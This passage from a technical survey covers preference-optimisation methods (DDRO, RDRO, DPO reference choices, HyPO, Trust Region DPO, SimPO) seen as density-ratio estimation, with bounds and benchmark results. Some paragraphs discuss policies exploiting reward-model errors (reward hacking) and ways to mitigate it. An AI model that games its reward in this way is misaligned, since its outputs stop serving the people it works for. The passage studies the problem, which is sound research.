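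with the same $\alpha$ for every prompt. This is true if annotators label the reference model's own outputs and approve a share $\alpha$ of them on every prompt. The aim is a policy equal to $p^+$. DDRO gets there by fitting the ratio of bad to good, $p^-/p^+$. Dividing the mixture by $p^+$, solving for this ratio and putting the policy in place of $p^+$ gives

$$g_\theta=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\alpha\right),$$

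and the logistic loss is $\log(1+g_\theta)$ on good responses and $\log(1+1/g_\theta)$ on bad ones.

The attraction is statistical consistency, meaning that the policy converges to $p^+$ as data accumulate, even if people's preferences go round in circles. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the expected squared error of the policy's probabilities is at most

$$\frac{2(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 m_+^2\,\mu}\Big[4\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)\,(\mathcal{R}_{n^+}+\mathcal{R}_{n^-})+\inf_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta)\Big].$$

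The $\mathcal{R}$ terms measure the flexibility of the model class and usually shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of good or bad responses. The last term is zero if the model can express $p^+$. $\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ bounds the steepness of the loss, and $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the convex function that defines the loss.

The bound is weak because it depends on $1/m_+^2$, where $m_+$ is the smallest probability that $p^+$ gives to any response it can produce. If the tokens of a 100-token answer each have a probability of about $1/e$, the answer has a probability of about $e^{-100}$, and $1/m_+^2$ is at least about $e^{200}$, or $7\times10^{86}$. A squared difference between two probabilities can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at any realistic sample size, although it still guarantees convergence in the limit. The theorem also assumes that the model's ratio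 stays within a bounded interval, which rules out the divergence.

Gradients spiked during training. The case $\alpha=0.5$ shows why. If $s$ is the computed ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the loss is $\log(2/s)$ on a good response and $\log(2/(2-s))$ on a bad one. The gradient of each loss is the gradient of the response's log-probability times a coefficient, which is $-1$ for good responses and $s/(2-s)$ for bad ones. For a bad response, the coefficient is 1 at the start of training, when $s=1$, but 19 when $s=1.9$ and 199 when $s=1.99$. At $s=2$ the loss is infinite. A ratio of 2 is a rise of only 0.69 nats in the response's log-probability, which a 500-token answer reaches with an average rise of 0.0014 nats per token.

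Higuchi and Suzuki fixed the spikes by passing each loss through the function $\log\sigma$, which flattens large values. The coefficients become $-s/(2+s)$ for good responses and $s/(4-s)$ for bad ones, so neither exceeds 1 in size. But Takahashi and colleagues point out that the consistency guarantee no longer applies to the altered loss. For $\alpha=0.5$, if the correct ratio for a response is $r$, the altered loss is lowest at a ratio of $3r-2$, provided that value lies between 0 and 2, so a response that should become 20 per cent more likely becomes 60 per cent more likely. The KL penalty in DDRO's objective does not correct this in practice, because the implementation leaves it out of the gradient.

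The patched method still did fairly well. With LLaMA 7B, it scored 9.9 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 5.9 per cent for KTO. However, KTO won more comparisons on AlpacaEval at every model size. When Higuchi and Suzuki split paired data into single labelled responses, DDRO beat DPO on AlpacaEval at all four sizes, even though DPO could use the pairs.

### RDRO and the relative ratio

Yamada and colleagues had already proposed a way to stop a ratio from diverging, which is to mix some of the numerator into the denominator. For distributions $p$ and $q$, their *relative density ratio* is

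$$r_\alpha=\frac{p}{\alpha p+(1-\alpha)q}.$$

It can't exceed $1/\alpha$, because the denominator is never smaller than $\alpha p$. With $\alpha=0$ it is the ordinary ratio.

Relative Density Ratio Optimization (RDRO), by Takahashi and colleagues, uses the good responses as $p$ and the bad ones as $q$. Under DDRO's mixture assumption, the denominator is then exactly the reference model, so the relative ratio is $p^+/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the policy's version of it is simply $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Let $T$ be the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and let $\varphi(T)=\log(1+e^T)$. The logistic loss is

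$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\varphi(T)]+\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[\varphi(T)-T].$$

The mixture assumption turns the average over the reference model into $\alpha$ times the average over good responses plus $1-\alpha$ times the average over bad ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDRO}}=\mathbb{E}_{p^+}\big[(1+\alpha)\varphi(T)-T\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{p^-}\big[\varphi(T)\big].$$

The derivative of $\varphi$ is $\sigma$, so the gradient coefficients are

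$$c^+=(1+\alpha)\,\sigma(T)-1,\qquad c^-=(1-\alpha)\,\sigma(T).$$

The first coefficient always lies between $-1$ and $\alpha$, and the second between 0 and $1-\alpha$. A negative coefficient raises the response's probability, and a positive one lowers it. The coefficient for good responses reaches zero when $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}=1/\alpha$ and becomes positive beyond that point, so the loss itself stops the policy from raising a response's probability further. The table compares the coefficients for $\alpha=0.5$.

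| Ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | DDRO, good | DDRO, bad | Patched DDRO, good | Patched DDRO, bad | RDRO, good | RDRO, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.14 | −0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.33 | 0.33 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.9 | −1 | 19 | −0.49 | 0.90 | −0.02 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −1 | undefined | −0.67 | undefined | +0.20 | 0.40 |

Patched DDRO pushes a good response harder the more likely it already is, and RDRO does the opposite. RDRO therefore offers some protection against displacement, because a good response that loses probability gets a stronger push upwards. In DPO, the push on a pair fades once the margin is wide, even if the preferred response has lost most of its probability. Ordinary gradient clipping would not have the same effect as RDRO, because it shrinks the whole batch's gradient after a few extreme responses have already set its direction.

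Takahashi and colleagues logged gradients and log-ratios for RDRO and patched DDRO on Llama-8B. RDRO had larger gradients, but its log-ratios moved less for both good and bad responses. They argue that a method should count as stable if it avoids explosions and large departures from the reference model, whether or not its gradients are small.

Their error bound has the leading factor $2/(\alpha\mu)$, without $m_+$, so it is much tighter. This is a smaller advance than it seems because both theorems measure error as a squared difference between probabilities of whole responses. If no good answer has a probability above $e^{-50}$, a policy that never produces any of them has a squared error of at most $e^{-100}$. The constant $\mu$ is also a problem because the curvature of the logistic function at a ratio $r$ is $1/(r(1+r))$, which has a positive minimum only if the policy's ratios stay below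 some limit.

### How well RDRO works

Takahashi and colleagues trained four models and measured length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval. UF-G has one labelled response per prompt. MIX-14K has a good and a bad response per prompt, and DPO and SimPO used the paired version of the same data.

| Data | Method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
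| UF-G | KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| UF-G | DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| UF-G | RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K | KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| MIX-14K | DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K | RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| MIX-14K (pairs) | DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| MIX-14K (pairs) | SimPO | 6.6 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 15.9 |

On UF-G, RDRO beat both rivals on the two Llama models by statistically significant margins. On MIX-14K it had no clear advantage over DDRO. DPO was well ahead on both Qwen models, but RDRO beat it on both Llama models without using the pairs. Llama-8B showed a similar pattern on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. RDRO scored 70.1 per cent and DDRO 61.5 after training on UF-G, but their scores were almost the same after MIX-14K. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that having both kinds of response for every prompt makes alignment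 easier, so the choice of method matters less. If so, a bounded ratio is most useful when feedback is sparse, as it is when users rate single answers.

### The price of the bound

By Bayes' rule, the distribution of good responses is

$$p^+(y|x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\frac{P(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{\alpha}.$$

The ideal policy is what we would get by sampling from the reference model and discarding every output the annotators reject. With $\alpha=0.5$, it can at most double the probability of any output, and its KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, for a whole answer. DDRO has the same limits because it shares the same assumption and target.

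The KL-regularised objective can require a much larger ratio. In the toy problem, its target ratio for output C is 11.9. If we split compared pairs of reference outputs into good and bad responses, as in MIX-14K, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and RDRO's target is the distribution of chosen responses, in which C's ratio is only 1.85.

The bound also shrinks the differences among the best responses. With $\alpha=0.5$, responses that are 10, 100 and 1,000 times as common among good answers as among bad ones have relative ratios of 1.82, 1.98 and 1.998. An implicit reward equal to the logarithm of this ratio would hardly distinguish a strong answer from an outstanding one.

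Using the same $\alpha$ for every prompt makes the problem worse on hard prompts. If the reference model succeeds 5 per cent of the time on a prompt, the correct ratio for a good answer can be as high as 20, but RDRO with $\alpha=0.5$ can't estimate a ratio above 2. Takahashi and colleagues propose estimating $\alpha$ separately for each prompt with a small model. In their tests, though, RDRO was not very sensitive to $\alpha$, and it beat DDRO on UF-G at every value they tried.

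The mixture assumption did not strictly hold in those tests, because the responses in UltraFeedback, the source of UF-G and part of MIX-14K, could not have come from the reference models. The dataset dates from 2023, before Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 were released. The loss still fits the relative ratio between good and bad responses in the data, but multiplying that ratio by the reference model's probabilities may not give values that sum to 1. The consistency theorem therefore does not strictly cover the experiments in which RDRO did best.

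### Correcting the loss instead of the ratio

Kato and Teshima keep the ordinary ratio and correct the loss. Capping the model's output does not work, because the model then gives the maximum to every numerator sample and zero to every denominator sample. Instead they assume that the true ratio never exceeds some bound, and choose a constant $C$ smaller than 1 divided by that bound. The difference $p_{\mathrm{de}}-C\,p_{\mathrm{nu}}$ between the denominator and the scaled numerator is then positive everywhere, so the average of any non-negative quantity weighted by it should be positive too. In a finite sample, a model that fits the two sets separately can make the estimate of that average negative. The corrected loss replaces negative values with zero. For LSIF it is

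$$-\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\mathrm{nu}}\Big[r-\tfrac{C}{2}r^2\Big]+\max\Big(0,\;\tfrac12\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\mathrm{de}}[r^2]-\tfrac{C}{2}\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\mathrm{nu}}[r^2]\Big).$$

When the second term is zero, the first is lowest at $r=1/C$, so raising the ratio further no longer helps. RDRO relies on the same inequality with $\alpha$ in place of $C$, since the mixture assumption makes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}-\alpha p^+$ equal to $(1-\alpha)p^-$. Because the bad responses are real samples from that difference, RDRO doesn't need to replace negative estimates with zero.

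In the 50-dimensional test, the correction cut the neural network's error from 8.7 to 1.6 at its best setting, slightly below the kernel method's 1.8. Kato and Teshima found that a loose upper bound on the ratio is good enough, but one that is far too high can hurt performance. In their image experiment, they knew the ratio's true maximum was 2. For the KL-regularised target, the only general bound is $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. With a gap of 5 and $\beta=0.1$, that is $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$.

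## Which model should serve as the reference?

Another way to keep the ratio under control is to choose a different reference model. Developers use the starting checkpoint by default, mainly because it is already available, but neither theory nor experiment shows that it is always the best choice.

### What statistics asks of a noise distribution

Gutmann and Hyvärinen's *noise-contrastive estimation* learns an unknown data distribution $p_d$ by training a classifier to separate data from samples of a known noise distribution $p_n$. The classifier learns the ratio $p_d/p_n$, and multiplying by $p_n$ recovers $p_d$. The noise distribution corresponds to the reference model, since both are denominators we know exactly and we only have to learn the numerator.

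The noise has to cover the data, since nothing limits the fitted ratio in a region where all the samples are data. It should also be hard to distinguish from the data, to avoid the density chasm. Noise with the same distribution as the data meets both requirements and was the conventional recommendation.

Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, showed that other noise gives more accurate estimates. They fixed the total number of samples and looked for the noise that minimises the squared error of the estimated parameters. If noise samples far outnumber data samples, or if the noise is already almost identical to the data, the answer is

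$$p_n(x)\;\propto\;p_d(x)\,\big\|I_F^{-1}\,g(x)\big\|,$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the parameters and $I_F$ is the Fisher information, the covariance of $g$. The best noise therefore follows the data but puts extra weight on points whose probability changes most when the parameters change. For the mean of a normal distribution, the extra factor is the distance from the mean. The best noise then has zero density at the data's own peak, where a small shift of the mean changes almost nothing, and is densest one standard deviation to either side. The formulas of Chehab and colleagues imply that, in the limit of many noise samples, this removes about 36 per cent of the error that the noise adds.

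The result also holds when the noise must come from the same family as the data. For estimating the variance of a normal distribution with equal numbers of data and noise samples, the best normal noise has 3.84 times the variance of the data. A follow-up paper, *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), reports that the formula is useful far from the limits where it is exact.

We cannot apply the formula directly to a language model, because computing the best noise requires the distribution we are trying to learn. The worked examples also have only one parameter each, while language models have billions. Still, the result is evidence against the intuition that the best reference is the one closest to the target.

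### Three jobs for one model

In noise-contrastive estimation, the noise distribution is both the denominator of the ratio and the source of the noise samples. A reference model often has both roles, as the denominator of the implicit reward and the source of the outputs that annotators compare, and is also the model towards which the KL penalty pulls the policy.

These jobs can go to different models. Suppose we take the log-ratio $\log(\pi_1/\pi_a)$ as a reward and train a policy on it with $\beta=1$ and a KL penalty towards a model $\pi_b$. The closed form from the first section gives an optimum proportional to

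$$\pi_b(y|x)\,\frac{\pi_1(y|x)}{\pi_a(y|x)}.$$

If $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ are the same model, they cancel and training reproduces $\pi_1$. Otherwise, training starts from $\pi_b$ and applies the change that turned $\pi_a$ into $\pi_1$. DPO cannot separate the roles of $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$, because its loss uses a single $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for both.

The source of the samples doesn't appear in either formula. DPO reaches the same $\pi^*$ whichever model wrote the responses if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data are unlimited, the policy is flexible enough and every response appears in enough comparisons. With finite data, the source matters a lot. In the toy problem with outputs A, B and C, about 20 of every 1,000 pairs sampled from the reference model compare C with A or B. If the pairs come from $\pi^*$ instead, about 210 do, so we learn far more about C, the output with the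 largest ratio. We would learn nothing about A from a source that never produced it. When the policy can't express the true reward, a different mix of comparisons leads to a different policy, by Gopalan and colleagues' result.

The mixture assumption in DDRO and RDRO requires the reference model to be the source of the responses. DPO's target also depends on the source when the labels only record which of two models produced each response. In that case, DPO applies the ratio between those two models to a reference model that may have produced neither response.

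### Changing the penalty and the reference in DPO

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) ran the first systematic tests of these choices in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, one based on Mistral and one (Tulu 2) based on Llama 2, and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval2. Other models had written the responses in UltraFeedback, so none came from the reference model.

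With the starting checkpoint as the reference, the best penalty was weaker than the usual $\beta=0.1$ from earlier projects. The Mistral model scored 14.03 at $\beta=0.1$, 16.25 at 0.01, and 12.36 at 0.005. Tulu 2 scored highest at $\beta=0.02$, with 10.46, and produced degenerate text at 0.005.

Liu and colleagues also checked how often the Mistral model gave the preferred response of a pair the higher probability. This share rose from 43.5 per cent before training to 49.5 per cent at $\beta=0.1$, 60.5 at 0.01 and 70.4 at 0.005, while the implicit reward ranked 72 to 77 per cent of pairs correctly at all three values. With a strong penalty (large $\beta$), the trained model therefore keeps many of the reference model's rankings even when the ratio between the two models ranks most pairs correctly. Weakening the penalty reverses more of those rankings, but it also lets the probabilities of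 a few tokens change enormously. The end-of-answer token lost the most probability, which made answers longer.

Replacing the implicit reward with $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$ tests whether DPO needs a reference at all. The best Mistral model trained this way scored 12.84, and its answers were twice as long as those of the best DPO model. Using the starting checkpoint's probability of the answer without the prompt as the denominator gave 13.63. ORPO, a published reference-free method, scored 14.7 in a comparable setting, which is better than DPO at $\beta=0.1$ but worse than DPO at its best setting. The earlier finding that ORPO beat DPO therefore depended on a poor choice of $\beta$.

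The final experiment used stronger models as the reference. On the same benchmark, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scores 20.55 by itself and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scores 34.40. The table gives the best score over all values of $\beta$.

| Model in training | Before DPO | Reference: itself | Reference: Mistral v0.2 | Reference: Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
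| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Each model did best with a stronger reference from its own family, and the strongest reference did not help the Mistral model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to be similar to the model being trained, but with two models and two references this is little more than a guess. The two apparently don't need to share a tokenizer, since Tulu 2 and Llama 3 divide text differently and DPO uses only each model's probability for the whole answer.

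The best $\beta$ with a suitable stronger reference was 1.0, fifty to a hundred times the best value for the starting checkpoint. At $\beta=1$, the gradient from a pair almost disappears once the policy favours the preferred response by 3 nats more than the reference does, whereas at $\beta=0.01$ that takes 300 nats. Training at $\beta=1$ therefore mostly raises the policy's preferences to the level of the reference's, which is a form of distillation. The Mistral model's final score of 20.25, just below its reference's 20.55, fits this explanation. So the gain may come more from learning from a better model than from estimating a ratio with a better denominator.

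### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

Even a good reference model often gives the rejected response in a preference pair a higher probability than the preferred one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call such pairs *pessimistic*. About 45 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs were pessimistic even for a Llama-3-8B reference that had already been through preference training. Some of these pairs may be pessimistic only because the preferred response is longer, since Yuan and colleagues used total log-probabilities, which are usually lower for longer responses.

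DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}))$. Take $\beta=1$, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=-3$ and $\Delta_\theta=-1$. The policy still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one, but the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12 because the policy has improved on the reference by 2 nats. Without a reference, the weight would be 0.73. Yuan and colleagues call this early drop in weight *premature satisfaction*. Their method, HyPO, replaces $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with $\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It ignores the reference on pessimistic pairs, where the reference favors the rejected response, and matches DPO on all others.

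The clipping adds almost nothing to the training time. With everything else held fixed, it raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval2 from 24.3 to 28.8. The policy gave the preferred response the higher probability in 60.4 per cent of held-out pairs, up from 55.9 per cent. Adding a supervised term to DPO, as others have done to counter likelihood displacement, gave 26.1 on AlpacaEval2. Yuan and colleagues' headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2 per cent over DPO, comes from a version that also uses a better reference model and an additional fixed margin. That version scored 34.7 for Llama-3-8B, so the clipping accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points gained.

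Whether the original weight is a mistake depends on what DPO is supposed to estimate. The KL-regularised objective doesn't require the better response to be more likely. In the toy problem, $\pi^*$ gives C, the best output, only 0.29 times the probability it gives A. Fitting HyPO's loss to unlimited comparisons of C and A with $\beta=1$ would make C about 19 times as likely as A. That might be a better policy, but its log-ratio to the reference model no longer equals the reward. HyPO's gains are therefore evidence that the usual reference is a poor centre for the penalty on many pairs, but HyPO loses the density ratio interpretation on those pairs.

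The size of the effect also depends on $\beta$. The controlled run used $\beta=0.01$, at which an improvement of 2 nats barely changes the weight, and the weight falls to 0.12 only after an improvement of 200 nats. Long answers can reach such differences, but the problem was less immediate in that run than the example with $\beta=1$ suggests. Yuan and colleagues point out that HyPO can amplify label noise. If the annotator was wrong and the reference model right, HyPO pushes the model further toward the wrong label than DPO would.

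### References that move

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) update the reference during training. Their Trust Region DPO either copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps (a hard update) or mixes a fraction $\alpha$ of the policy's parameters into the reference at every step (a soft update). On Llama-3-8B, starting from a model with supervised fine-tuning only, DPO scored 18.2 on AlpacaEval2, soft updates 27.3 and hard updates 27.7. Starting from Meta's instruction-tuned model, the scores were 40.3, 43.5 and 42.8. But on summarisation with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, soft updates did worse than DPO, winning 40.0 per cent of comparisons and losing 47.8 per cent.

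They attribute the gain to the shape of the loss. Part of its curvature is proportional to $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, where $m$ is the margin between the implicit rewards. This factor falls from 0.25 at $m=0$ to 0.007 at $m=5$, so if training has begun to lower the probability of preferred responses, the loss does little to reverse the trend once the margin is large. Copying the policy into the reference resets every margin to zero and restores the curvature. It also restores the weight on pessimistic pairs, which rises from 0.12 to 0.5 in the example with $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=-3$ and $\Delta_\theta=-1$.

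Long reinforcement learning runs reset the reference for a similar reason. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses a KL penalty to keep training stable and outputs varied, but reports that the penalty increasingly dominates the loss as the policy moves away from the reference, until updates become small. Its method therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and restarts the optimiser. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) states that training against a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps.

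A run with resets looks like telescoping, with the snapshots as waymarks between the original reference $\pi_0$ and the final policy $\pi_k$. Each step is smaller than the whole distance. Suppose training on the toy problem with $\beta=1$ reaches its optimum, which becomes the new reference, and training then reaches the new optimum. The two steps have KL divergences of 0.30 and 0.67 nats, while the final policy is 2.21 nats from the original reference. In reinforcement learning, each step also has fresh samples from the current policy.

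But telescoping has a fixed destination, a distribution that we already have samples from, and a chain of resets does not. If every round reaches its optimum for the same reward, the result after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is what a single run with $\beta/k$ would give. In the toy problem, C has a probability of 0.12 after one round, 0.59 after two and 0.999 after five. Each penalty is as strong as the first, but together they permit any distance from the original model. If the reward for C was an error of the reward model, resets magnify it.

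The analogy is weaker still for Trust Region DPO, because its preference data are fixed. Moving the reference makes the ratios in the loss smaller, but the method samples no new responses from the intermediate policies, so the gap between the policy and the data keeps growing. However, in ordinary telescoping the errors of several estimated ratios combine, and language models avoid this problem because anyone who has kept the original checkpoint can compute $\pi_k/\pi_0$ directly.

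Gorbatovski and colleagues compared resets with lowering $\beta$ on dialogue with Pythia 2.8B. At the same KL divergence from the original model, the runs with moving references produced better answers according to GPT-4, especially when that divergence was large. Lowering $\beta$ would work equally well if resets only changed where training ends up, so the benefit seems to come from the route it takes. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation, arguing that a policy exploiting a reward model's errors often sits on a sharp peak of the reward. They report that resets lead to flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate, and that penalising the size of the gradient directly worked better than a KL penalty across their experiments. Their theory assumes continuous,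 normally distributed actions, so it is only suggestive for text, and it doesn't rule out regions where the reward is flat and wrong.

### Doing without a reference

SimPO removes the reference model altogether. Its reward is the average log-probability per token,

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x),$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the answer, and the loss requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed margin $\gamma$. Training needs one model in memory instead of two, and it optimises the probabilities that the model will use to generate text. Premature satisfaction cannot occur. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3-8B, SimPO scored 30.7 against DPO's 24.3, though below Trust Region DPO at 31.8 and the full version of HyPO.

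*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) shows that the SimPO loss, without its length normalisation and margin, follows from maximising the average reward plus $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. The best policy gives each string a probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. (Liu and colleagues had proved the same equivalence for their test without a reference.) The density ratio reading still applies, because maximising entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from a uniform distribution. SimPO's implicit reference model therefore gives every string the same probability.

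A uniform distribution is a very poor reference for text. It does little harm in the toy problem, where C gets a probability of 0.84. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{2500}$ strings of 500 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, and a uniform reference gives each one as much weight as a good answer. Only the reward can then keep the policy away from gibberish, and a reward model is trained on hardly any of it.

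Çağatan and Akgün tested the entropy objective in reinforcement learning, where the policy generates its own answers. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. Training with a KL penalty works well at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but with the entropy objective all three models soon began to exploit the reward model at that rate, whatever the weight on entropy. At $10^{-7}$ the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably and improved, but it did equally well with an entropy weight of zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed even at $5\times10^{-8}$ and never beat its starting point, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was stable at $10^{-7}$.

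They attribute the failures to the lack of anything keeping the policy close to its reference. A KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from its reference and pulls it back. The entropy term instead gives the policy a larger reward for an answer as that answer becomes less likely. Reversing the sign of the entropy term stopped the failure in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and limiting the size of each update did not stop it there either. These were single runs on one task, so the middle-sized model may have done worst partly by chance.

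SimPO works because it learns from a fixed dataset of ordinary answers and its updates shrink once the margin is wide. Çağatan and Akgün measured the batch average of $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x))$ during a DPO run and found that it stayed within a fairly narrow range. They infer that the reference in offline training may mostly supply a bounded margin, which SimPO's constant $\gamma$ can imitate. But batch averages can hide large differences between pairs, and Yuan and colleagues' results depend on those differences.

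### Which reference for a larger teacher?

In on-policy distillation, a student model generates answers and learns to match a teacher's probabilities on them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, generalise this by treating the teacher's log-ratio to a reference model as a reward with weight $\lambda$. The student's target becomes proportional to

$$\pi_T(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\lambda-1},$$

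where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. At $\lambda=1$ the reference cancels, so the choice matters only for other values. If the teacher is a copy of the student that has been through reinforcement learning, the natural reference is the checkpoint they share. A larger teacher leaves two candidates, the student's own starting checkpoint and the teacher's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning.

The log-ratio to the student's checkpoint is a sum of two parts:

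$$\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_{\text{student}}}=\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_{\text{teacher base}}}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher base}}}{\pi_{\text{student}}}.$$

The first part is the implicit reward, which is what reinforcement learning changed. The second is the difference between the large and small models before that training, including everything the large model learned that the small one didn't. This second part can be larger than the first, as in this invented example with log-probabilities in nats.

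| | Student | Teacher base | Teacher | Log-ratio to student | Log-ratio to teacher base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | −60 | −45 | −43 | 17 | 2 |
| Answer 2 | −50 | −42 | −37 | 13 | 5 |

Reinforcement learning favoured answer 2, but the ratio to the student's checkpoint is higher for answer 1 because model size matters more for that answer. Setting $\lambda$ above 1 would then reward the student most for text it is least able to produce.

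Yang and colleagues tested the alternative, *reward correction*, on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. The teachers were 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models that they trained with reinforcement learning, one on mathematics and one on code. With $\lambda=1.25$, switching the reference to the teacher's earlier checkpoint improved the student's average on four mathematics benchmarks and on three coding benchmarks. The uncorrected ratio, which uses the student's checkpoint as the reference, is noisy but still useful. When the same student learned from a 30-billion-parameter teacher, using this ratio with $\lambda=1.25$ beat ordinary distillation by 2.3 points.

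The correction takes more computation, because a 4-billion-parameter reference, rather than a 1.7-billion-parameter one, has to score every sampled answer. It also requires a checkpoint that developers often don't release. Yang and colleagues could not obtain one for the 30-billion-parameter teacher, so they tested the correction only with teachers they had trained themselves, which were a little over twice the student's size.

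## What does a KL anchor control, and what does it leave free?

A KL anchor limits the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model only on average. The mean can stay small while a few outputs have very large ratios.

The earlier policy with one special answer has a variant that copies its reference model 99 per cent of the time and spends the other 1 per cent on outputs that are a million times rarer under the reference model than under the policy. These rare outputs add $0.01\times\ln 10^6$, or about 0.14 nats, to the KL divergence. The remaining outputs are slightly less likely under the policy than under the reference model and subtract about 0.01 nats, so the total is 0.128 nats. The mean ratio over the policy's outputs rises from 1 to about 10,000. If the rare outputs were a trillion times rarer under the reference model than under the policy, the KL divergence would only double,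 to 0.27 nats, but the mean ratio would be ten billion.

At $\beta=0.1$ the KL penalty for the original policy is only 0.013 units of reward. At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, an output's ratio is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so this policy is optimal if the reward model overrates the rare outputs by 1.4 units.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, describe the whole distribution of the ratio instead of its mean. Their *coverage profile* is the share of one distribution's outputs whose ratio to a second distribution is at least $N$. They prove that, for $N\ge e$,

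$$P_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\ge N\right]\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\ln N-1}.$$

At a KL divergence of 0.128 nats, the bound allows at most 1.0 per cent of the policy's outputs to have a ratio of $N=10^6$ or more, so the example is about as bad as this divergence permits. At 5 nats, the bound rises to 39 per cent.

The KL divergence can also be large when a model's error is small. If a model learns a coin's bias from a few tosses that all land tails, it may give heads a probability of zero. The KL divergence of the true coin from the model is then infinite, even if the true coin lands heads only once in a thousand tosses. Chen and colleagues, whose ratio compares the training data with a pre-trained model, found a milder case in a graph reasoning task. The KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the answer, while the coverage profile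 at the end of training did not depend on length. The profile was also a better predictor than the KL divergence of whether at least one of many sampled answers would be correct.

### What the data must cover

The theory of offline reinforcement learning, which studies learning from a fixed dataset, measures coverage with the coefficient

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

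This is the mean ratio from the example above, and it equals 1 plus the variance of the ratio under the reference model. Here the compared responses also come from the reference model. A method has a *single-policy* guarantee if the amount of data it needs to match some good policy depends only on that policy's coefficient. It has an *all-policy* guarantee if the amount depends on the largest coefficient of any policy that training could produce.

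In the toy problem with outputs A, B and C, the coefficient is 2.41 for the ideal policy and 100 for a policy that always produces C. It could easily be $e^{100}$ for a policy that always gives one particular long answer, so all-policy guarantees are of little use for text.

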